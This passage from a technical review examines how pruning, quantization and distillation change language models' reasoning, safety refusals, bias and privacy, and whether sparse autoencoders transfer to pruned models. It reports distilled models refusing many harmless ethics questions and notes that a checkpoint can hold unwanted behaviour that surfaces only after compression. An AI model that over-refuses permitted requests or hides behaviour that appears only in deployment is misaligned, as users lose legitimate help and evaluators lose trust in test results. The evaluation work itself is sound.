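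However, the change lowered Qwen's score by about four points on HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. With AWQ quantization, the same reasoning text lowered Qwen's HellaSwag score from 79.6 to 54.7 and hardly improved its reasoning. A developer who reported only the reasoning scores would miss both drops.

The language of the calibration text also matters. Kurz and colleagues removed half the weights of two multilingual models, Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, using 512 calibration passages in one of seven languages. Perplexity in a given language was lowest when the calibration text was in that language. After pruning with SparseGPT, for example, Llama's perplexity in Arabic was 19.1 with Arabic calibration text and 39.8 with English. The parent's was 13.7.

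Task scores were less predictable. Matching the calibration language to the test language gave the best result in 58% of comparisons for Llama and 46% for Aya. A language picked at random would come first only about 14% of the time, so the test language is a good default, though, as Kurz and colleagues stress, it doesn't guarantee the best result.

There were odd exceptions. Russian calibration text gave the SparseGPT-pruned Llama its best MMLU score in all six languages tested, including English (48.2, against 38.5 with English text). On Belebele, a reading test, a mixture of all seven calibration languages did at least as well as the best single one in five of the six languages tested, though the differences were mostly within the margin of error.

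Kurz and colleagues suggest that calibration in the target language preserves features specific to that language but does little for the knowledge and reasoning all languages share. This would explain why perplexity improves more reliably than task scores. An evaluator should therefore test tasks in every language users will need, and not rely on perplexity.

Some of these results can't support retention figures. The unpruned Llama scored only 42.1% on Belebele in English, while nearly all the Wanda-pruned versions scored between 67% and 70%. Removing half the weights is unlikely to have improved the model's reading that much. More likely, the parent handled the prompt format badly. If a derived model does far better than its parent, the evaluator should read the parent's answers before calculating retention.

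### Small models and light pruning

Von Rad and colleagues tested the Qwen3 family on GSM8K and found that small models lose much more of their reasoning ability than large ones when half their weights are removed.

| Qwen3 model | Parent | Wanda, 50% | SparseGPT, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 41.3 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| 1.7B | 69.0 | 12.1 | 17.9 |
| 4B | 84.5 | 57.8 | 50.0 |
| 8B | 88.0 | 63.0 | 63.2 |
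| 14B | 89.3 | 79.0 | 78.4 |
| 32B | 71.7 | 72.6 | 0.8 |

The 32B row doesn't fit the pattern. Pruning with SparseGPT reduced the model's GSM8K score almost to zero but raised its perplexity only from 7.0 to 7.9. The model was still fluent, so it may have failed to finish its answers or to put them in the expected form. The unpruned 32B model scored below the 14B one, which also suggests a problem with the test set-up.

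The evidence on light pruning is contradictory. In one experiment, von Rad and colleagues removed 9.62% of Llama 3.1 8B's weights, each time from a single part of the network. The model kept 93% to 97% of its knowledge score but only 10% to 21% of its reasoning score. If this result is right, light pruning can severely damage reasoning with little effect on knowledge.

But the result is hard to reconcile with the main experiment. Half of this model's attention weights make up about 9.6% of the weights in its layers, so the version pruned only in attention lost about half of its attention weights. It kept 21% of its reasoning performance. Wanda at 50% removed as large a share of the attention weights, plus half of the MLP weights, yet the model kept 40%. von Rad and colleagues don't state how they chose which weights to remove in the smaller experiment, and a cruder criterion might explain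 the difference.

Rath and Maliakkal found only a very small rise in stereotyped answers at 10% pruning, which is reassuring about stereotyping but isn't evidence about reasoning. A few hundred maths problems with written solutions would be enough to detect a collapse as large as the one von Rad and colleagues report, so there is little reason to skip the test after light pruning.

### What reasoning distillation changes

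Developers also use distillation to teach a small model to reason in writing, by training it on solutions from a stronger model. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared models made this way with ordinary instruction-tuned models and found mixed results.

| | Instruction-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, ordinary prompts | 17.7 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyped answers, ordinary prompts | 4.9% | 10.5% |
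| Refuses harmless ethics questions | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Declines questions about events after its training | 24.5% | 8.2% |
| Leaks private data, prompt encourages leaking | 96.5% | 49.7% |
| Leaks private data, prompt shows refusals | 22.4% | 5.1% |

Distillation clearly improved privacy, and toxicity stayed close to the baseline. But stereotyping doubled, and the safety score on a test of harmful requests fell from 80% to 20%.

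The distilled models' refusals became less appropriate. They refused many harmless questions, yet more often tried to answer questions about events they couldn't know about. A single refusal rate would average these two errors together, so the evaluator should test harmful, harmless and unanswerable requests separately. Part of the privacy gain may come from more frequent refusals, which would still protect the people whose data is in the prompt but could make the model less useful for legitimate requests.

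The most dramatic result was a loss of robustness. Deniz and colleagues used AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, which reword simple language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, to mislead the model. Distillation from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reduced the score of one base model, apparently Llama 3.1 8B, from 56.9 to 2.6, and also sharply reduced the score of Qwen2.5 14B. Another distillation method, IDA, lowered robustness moderately on Llama and raised it on Qwen, so distillation doesn't always cause such a large loss. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 67.2, so the students didn't simply inherit a weakness from their teacher.

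Deniz and colleagues blame the training procedure. The students learned only from text the teacher had written and received no corrections on their own text. In their view, this made the students overconfident in the teacher's exact wording, so small changes to the input could easily change the answer.

This may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for a score of 2.6. The tasks have two or three possible answers, so random guessing would score at least 33. A score near zero suggests that the scoring code often failed to find an answer, perhaps because the model wrote out its reasoning first. Scores on the unaltered tasks would help to settle this, because if they are also close to zero, the problem is the format and not robustness.

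As further evidence, Deniz and colleagues compared the models' internal activations on 50 altered prompts. At the last position of the prompt, the R1-distilled Llama's activations had almost no similarity to the base model's (a cosine similarity of 0.09), while the IDA version's stayed close (0.83). But a model trained to reason first produces a different next word from one that answers immediately, so its activations at that position should differ even if its judgement is just as robust.

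### Separating distillation from its training data

Neither study shows that distillation itself caused these changes. Besides having a teacher, a distilled model trains on different text from its baseline and sometimes starts from different weights. For example, Kini and colleagues compare DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but DeepSeek started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics. Some of the differences may have existed before distillation.

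Their categories also overlap. They put s1.1 in a separate group of models fine-tuned on written reasoning, but s1.1 learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it is also distilled in the broad sense. The fine-tuned group did far worse than the distilled group, with a toxicity score of 41.9 and an 83% refusal rate on harmless ethics questions. Both groups include models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so the amount and choice of training text probably explain much of the difference.

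A controlled experiment would train three copies of one checkpoint on the same prompts, the first with the teacher's answers, the second with the checkpoint's own answers, and the third with answers from people or an unrelated model. If all three become more prone to stereotyping, the cause is probably the prompts or the extra training. If only the first does, the cause is the teacher's answers. A fourth copy could train on the teacher's answers plus examples of proper refusals, to test whether leaving out such examples causes the increase.

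The cause of a problem matters when the developer wants to fix the problem, or when someone uses results for one distilled model to predict those for another. An evaluator who only has to decide whether to release a model doesn't need to know the cause.

### Testing the model that will run

A checkpoint can contain unwanted behaviour that appears only after compression. Because of this and the losses described above, the final tests have to use the exact model that people will use. Results for the parent, or for the pruned model before its last round of fine-tuning or quantization, can still help the evaluator find where a problem began. The evaluator should also test with the system prompt, output limits and serving software used in deployment, and record a checksum of the model file to show which version the results describe.

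The table lists what to repeat first when there isn't time for everything.

| Procedure | Evaluations to repeat first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Removing about 10% of weights | Maths with written solutions | Contradictory: near-collapse in one experiment by von Rad and colleagues, little change in stereotyping in Rath and Maliakkal's |
| Removing 50% of weights | Reasoning, open factual questions, other languages, misuse refusal, stereotyping, privacy without a reminder | Good for reasoning and recall (von Rad and colleagues; Kurz and colleagues); weaker for safety and fairness |
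| Removing two weights in every four | Everything, including knowledge | Large losses on Llama 3.1 8B (von Rad and colleagues) |
| Pruning again with new calibration text | Tasks and languages missing from that text | Direct comparisons by von Rad and colleagues and Kurz and colleagues |
| Shrinking a model and distilling it from its parent | Hard reasoning, misuse refusal, privacy | Low-Rank Clone cut MATH-500 from 75.6% to 15.8% (von Rad and colleagues) |
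| Distilling from a reasoning model | Harmful, harmless and unanswerable requests; stereotyping; original and reworded tasks; privacy | Large changes in both directions, not separated from the training data (Kini and colleagues; Deniz and colleagues) |
| Searching for replacements for a trained parent's layers | Reasoning and safety, plus long texts if the search shortened attention | No direct evidence here; inferred from the changes to the design |
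| Quantization, for comparison | Hard reasoning and other languages | Smaller losses than pruning in most tests (von Rad and colleagues) |

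## Testing sparse autoencoders on a pruned model

An inspector can often use the parent model's SAE on a pruned model, but has to check it first, and good reconstruction alone isn't enough to show that it still works. The evidence that it does is fairly good when Wanda or SparseGPT removes up to half the weights. There is almost no evidence for models that developers prune structurally and then distil, as NVIDIA and Mistral do.

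### How pruning moves the activations

Suppose a layer with weights $W$ turns an input $u$ into the activation $x = Wu$. Pruning changes the weights by $\Delta W$, so the activation becomes $x' = x+\delta$, with $\delta = \Delta W u$. Perturbation energy is the average squared length of this shift:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert \Delta W u\rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big(\Delta W\,\Sigma\,\Delta W^{\top}\big) = \sum_i \lambda_i \lVert \Delta W v_i\rVert^2, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[uu^{\top}].$$

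The $v_i$ are the principal directions of the inputs, and $\lambda_i$ is the mean squared size of the inputs along $v_i$. A change to the weights therefore changes the output more when it acts on directions where the inputs are large.

Gupte and colleagues use this quantity to limit how badly the parent's SAE can do after pruning. Let $f(x)$ be the SAE's reconstruction of $x$, and suppose that moving the input never moves the reconstruction more than $L$ times as far. Pruning moves the activation that the SAE has to match by $\lVert\delta\rVert$, and it moves the reconstruction by at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert$. The triangle inequality gives

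$$\lVert x'-f(x')\rVert \le \lVert x-f(x)\rVert + (1+L)\lVert\delta\rVert.$$

Squaring, averaging over inputs and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the cross term gives

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x'-f(x')\rVert^2 \le \big(\sqrt{E_0} + (1+L)\,\varepsilon\big)^2, \qquad E_0 = \mathbb{E}\lVert x-f(x)\rVert^2.$$

$E_0$ is the SAE's error on the parent. Because of the cross term, the same amount of pruning can harm an SAE more if it already fit the parent poorly.

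For example, take a neuron with weights 0.5 and 0.8, whose inputs have mean squares of 16 and 1. Removing the first weight produces a perturbation energy of $0.5^2\times16 = 4$, and removing the second produces $0.8^2\times1 = 0.64$. Magnitude pruning removes the first because it is smaller, while Wanda removes the second. If the SAE has $E_0 = 1$ and $L = 1$, the upper limit on its error is 25 after magnitude pruning and about 6.8 after Wanda.

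Wanda's score is exact when it removes one weight per output, but it can mislead when it removes several whose inputs are correlated. Suppose we must remove two of a neuron's four weights. The first two weights are 1 and their inputs are always equal. The other two are 1.1 and their inputs are independent of everything else. All inputs have mean 0 and mean square 1. Wanda scores the weights 1, 1, 1.21 and 1.21, so it removes the first two, with a predicted squared error of 2. Because their inputs are equal, the actual mean squared error is $(1+1)^2 = 4$. Removing one weight of each kind would give an error of only 2.21. A method that can adjust the surviving weights, as SparseGPT does, could remove the first weight and double the second without adding any error, then remove one of the others, for a total error of 1.21.

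The bound is more useful for explaining these differences than for certifying an SAE. It covers a single linear layer, but most SAEs take the residual stream as input, which combines the effects of pruning every earlier layer. The bound also needs a finite $L$, which doesn't exist for the SAEs in the main experiments. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, note that these SAEs, Google's public ones for Gemma 2, use an activation function called JumpReLU, which keeps a feature at zero until it crosses a threshold and then jumps to its full value. The bound is also very loose. With $L = 1$ and the energies Gupte and colleagues measured in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, it would allow a squared error of about 230 after magnitude pruning, while the measured error was 3.3.

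### Four checks from SAEBench

Gupte and colleagues tested the parent's SAEs on pruned models with four kinds of check from SAEBench, a standard suite for evaluating SAEs.

The reconstruction check replaces a layer's activations with the SAE's version of them and measures how far the model's predictions move. One of its measures is

$$\text{KL score} = 1-\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original}\,\Vert\,\text{with SAE})}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original}\,\Vert\,\text{activations set to zero})}.$$

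A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that is no better than replacing the activations with zeros scores 0. Another measure, explained variance, is the share of the activations' variation that the SAE reproduces.

Absorption occurs when specific features fire in place of a general one on some of the inputs the general feature should cover. Suppose an SAE has a feature for words that start with S, but it fires on only seven of ten such words, and features for particular words cover the other three. The absorption score is then 30%. Lower is better, because an inspector who relied on the general feature would miss those three words.

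Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether switching features off has the intended effect. A classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using data in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, so it partly learns gender. The tester then sets the SAE's gender features to zero. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, explain that the measure is accuracy on data without the correlation. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that the ablation restores:

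$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}}-A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{balanced}}-A_{\text{biased}}}.$$

If the biased classifier gets 60% on balanced data, one trained on balanced data gets 90%, and the ablation raises the biased one to 75%, the score is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether an ablation is selective. The tester trains a probe for each of several classes of text and ablates the features for one class. If ablating the features for book reviews lowers the book probe's accuracy by 30 points and that of two other probes by 5 points and 1 point, the score is $30-3 = 27$ points, or 0.27, where 3 is the average drop for the other two probes.

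A sparse autoencoder can have a good reconstruction score and still fail the last two checks, because the score averages over all features and tokens. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 barely affects that average, even if it is the feature an inspector cares about. The KL score is also inflated because its baseline is zeroed activations, which break most models, so even a mediocre reconstruction will score above 0.9.

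*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives stronger evidence for caution. It compares fully trained SAEs with versions whose decoder, which holds the feature directions, stays frozen at random values. The frozen versions explained less variance, but they matched the trained ones on cross-entropy loss, had similar KL divergence, and came within 3% of them on a causal editing test. An inspector should therefore run a frozen-decoder SAE as a baseline for every check, including interventions.

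Gupte and colleagues overstate what the four kinds of check show when they argue that, if all of them hold up, every standard SAE analysis carries over to the pruned model. The absorption test covers only first letters, and the ablation tests cover a few concepts such as gender and profession. It is also unclear whether the tests reuse the parent's feature labels. According to the main text, SCR repeats on the pruned model the same ablation that worked on the parent, but according to the appendix, it first finds the relevant features and then ablates them. If each model gets its own search, a steady score shows that ablating some features still has the same effect, though they may not be the ones the inspector labelled. To test the old labels, the inspector should choose the features on the parent and ablate the same ones in the pruned model.

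### Results on Gemma 2 2B

This model has public SAEs for all 26 layers. Gupte and colleagues removed half its weights and left the SAEs unchanged. Absorption here means the average fraction absorbed.

| Layers | Version | Energy $\varepsilon^2$ | KL score | Explained variance | Absorption | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | Parent | – | 0.994 | 0.898 | 0.067 | 0.171 | 0.027 |
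| | Magnitude | 57.4 | 0.985 | 0.842 | 0.076 | 0.113 | 0.019 |
| | Wanda | 31.9 | 0.993 | 0.879 | 0.069 | 0.149 | 0.019 |
| | SparseGPT | 26.7 | 0.992 | 0.873 | 0.072 | 0.133 | 0.020 |
| 9–17 | Parent | – | 0.989 | 0.876 | 0.067 | 0.305 | 0.042 |
| | Magnitude | 47.1 | 0.964 | 0.778 | 0.079 | 0.130 | 0.009 |
| | Wanda | 21.2 | 0.989 | 0.851 | 0.066 | 0.240 | 0.030 |
| | SparseGPT | 20.7 | 0.987 | 0.828 | 0.073 | 0.210 | 0.026 |
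| 18–25 | Parent | – | 0.978 | 0.868 | 0.121 | 0.389 | 0.068 |
| | Magnitude | 53.7 | 0.954 | 0.754 | 0.083 | 0.319 | 0.012 |
| | Wanda | 26.5 | 0.978 | 0.857 | 0.104 | 0.374 | 0.052 |
| | SparseGPT | 25.0 | 0.977 | 0.839 | 0.105 | 0.361 | 0.055 |

The middle layers show the danger of relying on reconstruction. After magnitude pruning, the KL score there is still 0.964, which sounds fine, but SCR has fallen by 57% and TPP by 79%. Wanda does much better. Even so, it lowers TPP by 24% to 30% in every group of layers, so an inspector who ablates a feature in the pruned model should expect more side effects than in the parent. (The parent's TPP scores are low to begin with, which means that ablations weren't very selective even before pruning.)

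The results support the theory's main prediction, that magnitude pruning has the highest energy and usually does the most damage, but not its predicted order for SparseGPT and Wanda. Wanda beats SparseGPT on KL score, explained variance and SCR in all three groups, and on SCR it does better in 24 of the 26 layers. SparseGPT is consistently better only on a score based on cross-entropy loss. These results contradict Gupte and colleagues' statement that SparseGPT, Wanda and magnitude pruning rank in that order without exception.

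Part of the explanation may be that Gupte and colleagues measured the energy on the calibration text, the same text SparseGPT used to fit its adjusted weights. SparseGPT's energy is probably somewhat higher on new text, and in the middle layers its advantage over Wanda was only 2% anyway. Measuring $\varepsilon^2$ on held-out text would settle this and take little compute.

Magnitude pruning also has the lowest absorption in the late layers, and in layers 21 to 23 its SCR is higher than the parent's. The low absorption may not mean the SAE is better. The test counts a word as absorbed only if a probe can still predict its first letter from the activations, so destroying that information would also lower the score.

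Gupte and colleagues conclude that the middle layers are the most vulnerable. All three methods damage SCR most in those layers, but magnitude pruning damages explained variance and TPP more in the late layers. The middle layers have the lowest perturbation energy, so the single-layer theory can't explain their vulnerability. Gupte and colleagues suggest that damage from the early layers accumulates there, though the late layers receive that damage too. A direct test would be to prune only layers 0 to 8 and run the checks on layers 9 to 17.

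Pruning the early layers less and the later ones more, at the same average sparsity, lowered perplexity from 212 to 148 with Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT. This fits the paper's explanation, but protecting the early layers could help for other reasons. The perplexities of 212 and 141 also show that the uniformly pruned models predicted text poorly.

Results for the other models varied widely. Gemma 2 9B kept about 90% of its SCR score after pruning with Wanda, while the much smaller Pythia 70M kept only about 21% with Wanda and 44% with SparseGPT. Mistral 7B's score hardly changed with any method, but it had public SAEs for only three layers.

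### Which features survive

A different approach is to train new SAEs on the pruned model and see how many of the old features reappear. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, did this for three small models. They counted an old feature as surviving if it and a feature in the new SAE were each other's nearest match in direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They also sorted the parent's features into fifths by how often they fire. The last column of the table shows the share of variance in the activations that the official SAE, trained on the parent, fails to reproduce. Llama had no official SAE.

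| Model and pruning | Perplexity (parent) | Features surviving | Rarest fifth | Most frequent fifth | Unexplained variance (parent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude, 30% | 333 (64) | 52% | 76% | 15% | 2.4% (1.1%) |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 30% | 822 (64) | 67% | 85% | 35% | 1.6% (1.1%) |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 50% | 34,020 (64) | 31% | 65% | 0.6% | 2.4% (1.1%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, magnitude, 30% | 2,359 (410) | 21% | 27% | 13% | 36.9% (26.7%) |
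| Gemma 2 2B, Wanda, 30% | 489 (410) | 79% | 87% | 55% | 28.3% (26.7%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, magnitude, 50% | 2,583 (18) | 51% | 77% | 1.5% | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 50% | 53 (18) | 71% | 91% | 23% | – |

Rare features survived far more often than frequent ones. In 11 of 17 conditions, the survival rate fell at every step from the rarest fifth of features to the most frequent fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features encode generic information in weights that many features share, so pruning is more likely to disturb them. This finding would reassure an inspector interested in rare, specific features, and it goes against the expectation that calibration data protects the features that are common in it.

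More features survived with Wanda than with magnitude pruning at the same sparsity, but feature survival didn't track model quality. On Gemma 3, more features survived with Wanda at 20% and 30% sparsity, but Wanda gave higher perplexity than magnitude pruning at 20%, 30% and 40%.

Borobia and colleagues also tested whether surviving features have more effect on the model's predictions. They took the 100 features with the closest matches and the 100 with the poorest, switched each off, and measured the change in predictions as a KL divergence. In the unpruned Gemma 3 the averages were 0.695 and 0.696, and the largest gap in any model was 1.2%. They conclude that survival doesn't predict causal importance.

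This null result is weak, because the test probably measured the SAE's reconstruction error rather than the effect of the features. To switch a feature off, the researchers replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature, then compared the predictions with the original model's. The reconstruction alone changes the predictions, since these SAEs leave 35% to 41% of the variance unexplained, and this error is the same for both groups of features. Only 64 of Gemma 3's 9,216 SAE features are active at a time, so the ablated feature was usually inactive on the final token, where the researchers measured the effect. The results across models fit this explanation. Among the three parent models, KL divergence was largest in the model with the largest SAE error and smallest in the model with the smallest error. After pruning, the error and the divergence both fell in the two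 Gemma models and both rose in Llama. A better test would compare each ablation with the full reconstruction and use only texts on which the feature is active.

### Good reconstruction of a broken model

Borobia and colleagues call official SAEs viable on models pruned with Wanda up to 50%. On Gemma 3, the unexplained variance rises only from 1.1% to 2.4%. But the pruned model has a perplexity of 34,020, about what it would get by choosing at random among 34,000 tokens at every step. An SAE that reproduces this model's activations may be working correctly, but it has very little behaviour left to explain. The SAE's features can't mean what they meant in the unpruned model if the pruned model no longer uses them to predict text.

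The low figure may also reflect how easy these activations are to reconstruct. The official SAE explains almost 99% of the parent's variance with about 11 active features. Borobia and colleagues' own SAEs, trained on the same model, explained only 63% with 64. One difference is that Borobia and colleagues first rescaled every coordinate to the same variance. If a few large coordinates dominate the raw activations, an SAE can explain nearly all the variance by reconstructing those accurately. An inspector can check for this by recomputing explained variance on rescaled activations, or by measuring how much of the raw variance a few principal components capture.

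Borobia and colleagues' own SAEs also fitted better as Gemma 3 got worse at predicting text. At 60% sparsity with Wanda, the model's perplexity was 110,751 and the variance the SAEs left unexplained had fallen to 24%. Borobia and colleagues see this as a sign of simpler activations, which is plausible, but simpler activations in a model that can't predict text aren't evidence that pruning makes models easier to understand.

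The results on Gemma 2 2B and Llama are better evidence. Removing 30% of weights with Wanda raised Gemma 2's perplexity by only 19% and the official SAE's unexplained variance from 26.7% to 28.3%. The unpruned model's perplexity of 410 is suspiciously high, probably because the test used short contexts, as Borobia and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone repeating these tests should first check that the pruned model still performs the task under study, and skip the SAE if it doesn't.

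### Whether a shared seed inflates survival

SAEs start from random weights, so two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds can learn different features. Borobia and colleagues found that only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matched across seeds. Because survival rates of 50% to 80% are far higher, they conclude that their results reflect pruning rather than the randomness of SAE training.

The comparison only works if the SAEs for the parent and the pruned model also had different seeds, and they probably didn't. Borobia and colleagues say that they used seed 0 as the reference for comparisons between conditions. A second SAE on the unchanged parent recovers about 3% of the features, so it is hard to see how an SAE with a new seed, trained on a pruned copy, could recover 80%. With a shared seed, both SAEs start with identical features, and any feature that training barely changes will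 be counted as having survived pruning.

This would also explain why rare features survive. A feature that seldom fires gets few updates, so it stays close to its starting point in both SAEs, while a frequent feature moves further and has more chances to diverge. Studies that used different seeds mostly found the opposite pattern. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that the most frequent features appeared in all nine of their SAEs and the rarest in only one, although many features that appeared only once also fired quite often. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that features which changed with the seed were mostly low-frequency responses to surface details of the text. It would be odd if pruning had the least effect on the features most sensitive to the seed.

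The 1.1% to 3.9% figure is itself unusually low.

| Source | Features in the SAE | Matched across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Borobia and colleagues | 9,216 to 18,432 | 1.1% to 3.9% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |

Other recent work reports higher agreement. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports 87.0% for SAEs with 4,096 features and 54.5% for SAEs with 32,768, and *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93.3% for an SAE with 15. The models and matching rules differ across these studies, but Paulo and Belrose's rule was stricter in one respect, since it required features to match in both the encoder and the decoder. Paulo and Belrose also found that longer training increased agreement, and they trained on 8 billion tokens. Borobia and colleagues collected activations from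 1.5 million tokens and reused them many times, so their SAEs may have stayed close to their random starting points.

Shared seeds have misled researchers before. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They think this partly explains why an earlier study could match features between neighbouring layers. Brzozowski and Chung report a similar problem with archetypal SAEs, a variant meant to be more stable. They attribute that stability to a shared starting point.

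A fair comparison would give the parent's SAE seed $A$ and the pruned model's SAE seed $B$, and divide by what the parent achieves against itself:

$$\text{adjusted survival} = \frac{\text{match}(\text{parent}_A,\ \text{pruned}_B)}{\text{match}(\text{parent}_A,\ \text{parent}_B)}.$$

A value near 1 would mean that pruning removed no more features than a change of seed does. Borobia and colleagues trained three to five SAEs for every condition and offer them on request, so someone could calculate this without new training. Measuring how far each feature moved from its initial direction would also help. Until then, the survival rates and the advantage of rare features are better treated as hypotheses. The transfer tests on official SAEs don't have this problem, because they use one fixed SAE for both models.

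### Choosing between reuse and retraining

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili compared three ways to get an SAE for Gemma 2 2B after Wanda had removed half the model's weights: reusing the parent's SAE, pruning that SAE, or training a new one on the pruned model. The table gives their results for the residual stream at layer 12. RAVEL tests whether changing one attribute, such as a city's country, leaves others, such as its language, unchanged. The RAVEL scores are averages over six attributes.

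| | Parent's SAE | SAE pruned by 25% | SAE pruned by 50% | New SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL score | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.981 | 0.978 |
| Explained variance | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.828 | 0.883 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.111 | 0.355 |
| RAVEL (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The reused SAE does well against the new one. The new SAE explains slightly more variance but has over three times as much absorption. (A caption in the paper wrongly describes higher absorption as better.) On a stricter measure, which counts only complete absorption, the new SAE does better by 0.001 to 0.102. On RAVEL, the new SAE is better for attributes of cities and worse for attributes of Nobel laureates. The new SAE's weaknesses may come from its training rather than from the pruned model, since Google trained its SAEs to a high standard that a second team may not match.

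Pruning the SAE seems to add little. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili present it as a substitute for retraining that takes little compute, but the unpruned SAE already works equally well. The main advantage of pruning it would be a smaller SAE. On GPT-2 Small, they removed about 90% of the SAE's weights with only a slight increase in reconstruction loss for the MLP outputs and the residual stream, which is another reason not to rely on that measure.

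Their results for MLP outputs are less reliable. The model's loss without any SAE is 5.056 in the column for the parent's SAE and 3.125 in the others. That loss doesn't depend on the SAE, so they apparently tested the parent's SAE on a different model or different text.

The fourth option is a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on the activations of two models. Its features can be shared by both models or specific to one, so it can reveal what pruning added or removed. A crosscoder can also be used to compare a student with its teacher.

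| Option | Cost | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse the parent's SAE | Running the checks | Whether known features still fire and still have the same effects | Anything new in the pruned model |
| Prune the parent's SAE | The checks, plus a search for a suitable sparsity | The same as reuse, with a smaller SAE | The same as reuse, plus features damaged by pruning the SAE |
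| Train a new SAE | One training run per layer and seed, then new labels | Features of the pruned model, including new ones | Which differences come from pruning and which from the seed |
| Train a crosscoder | A new joint dictionary for each pair of models, then new labels | Which features the models share and which only one has | Features that this training run happened not to learn |

After the general checks, an inspector who wants to know whether a few important features still work should start by reusing the parent's SAE. The inspector should run the same texts through both models, encode both sets of activations with that SAE, and compare when each feature fires, then ablate the feature in both models and compare the effects. This requires few resources, and it tests the features that matter instead of averaging over thousands of others.

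If a feature fails, or if the inspector wants to know how pruning changed the model, they need a new SAE or a crosscoder. Training several new SAEs with different seeds lets the inspector focus on the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. When there is only one SAE, Brzozowski and Chung's alignment score is a rough substitute. It is the inner product of a feature's encoder and decoder directions, and features that scored near 1 were more likely to appear in other SAEs (a correlation of 0.65).

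### Structured pruning

All the experiments above used unstructured pruning without further training. Gupte and colleagues leave structured pruning and distillation to future work, so what follows is reasoning rather than evidence.

The parent's SAE still runs on the pruned model if the developer removed only heads, MLP neurons or whole layers, because the residual stream keeps its original width. Deleting layer $\ell$ changes the stream just after it by $\delta = -F_\ell(h_\ell)$, where $F_\ell(h_\ell)$ is what the layer used to add. The perturbation energy at that point is $\mathbb{E}\lVert F_\ell(h_\ell)\rVert^2$, which an inspector can measure on the parent. The inspector also has to match SAEs to layers by their number in the parent. If the developer deleted layer 10, the new model's eleventh layer is the parent's twelfth, so the inspector has to use the SAE for the parent's twelfth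 layer.

Narrowing the residual stream is harder to deal with, because the activations have too few coordinates for the SAE. When the developer rotates the activations and drops some coordinates, as Mistral does, an inspector with the rotation matrix could map the remaining coordinates back to the original space. Right after pruning, the average squared error at that layer would be at least the mean squared size of the dropped coordinates. If those were small, the SAE might still work. Without the matrix, the inspector has no direct way to use the SAE.

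Distillation after pruning creates the biggest uncertainty. Training on trillions of tokens, as Mistral does, can change every weight and move features to new directions, even where the shape of the network stays the same. The distillation loss covers only the outputs, so it doesn't keep the internal activations close to those the SAE was trained on. An inspector could see how fast an old SAE stops working by running the checks on versions of the model saved before, during and after distillation. If a released model comes without those versions, the parent's SAE is worth a quick test if its dimensions match, but training a new one is safer.

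## Comparing a student's internal computation with its teacher's

Distillation trains a student only to match its teacher's outputs, so the student may compute them differently. An inspector who wants to reuse an explanation of the teacher has to check whether the two models give the same answers and whether they compute them in the same way. Comparing answers takes far less work, so it should come first. If the models often disagree, an explanation of the teacher can't fully explain the student.

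### Good students that disagree with their teachers

Fidelity is how closely a student's predictions match its teacher's. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of inputs on which both models make the same top prediction. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) showed in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that a student can be accurate without matching its teacher closely. They trained image classifiers to imitate a teacher with the same architecture, so the student had enough capacity to match it exactly. On handwritten digits, agreement exceeded 99%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it stayed below 80% even with extra synthetic training images. Adding those images raised agreement but lowered the student's accuracy, because the student had been more accurate than its teacher.

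Agreement also has to be compared with a baseline, because even two unrelated models with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of items. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained a second student in the same way from an independent teacher and measured how often it agreed with the first teacher. It often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as that teacher's own student did, so much of the agreement came from both models being right.

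The main cause of low fidelity was optimisation. One student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of its own training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started students at a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Agreement stayed low when the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mixture, but reached nearly 100% when they made up 37.5% or more. A student that starts as a lightly pruned copy of its teacher may therefore match it much better than one that starts from random weights, although Stanton and colleagues did not test pruned students.

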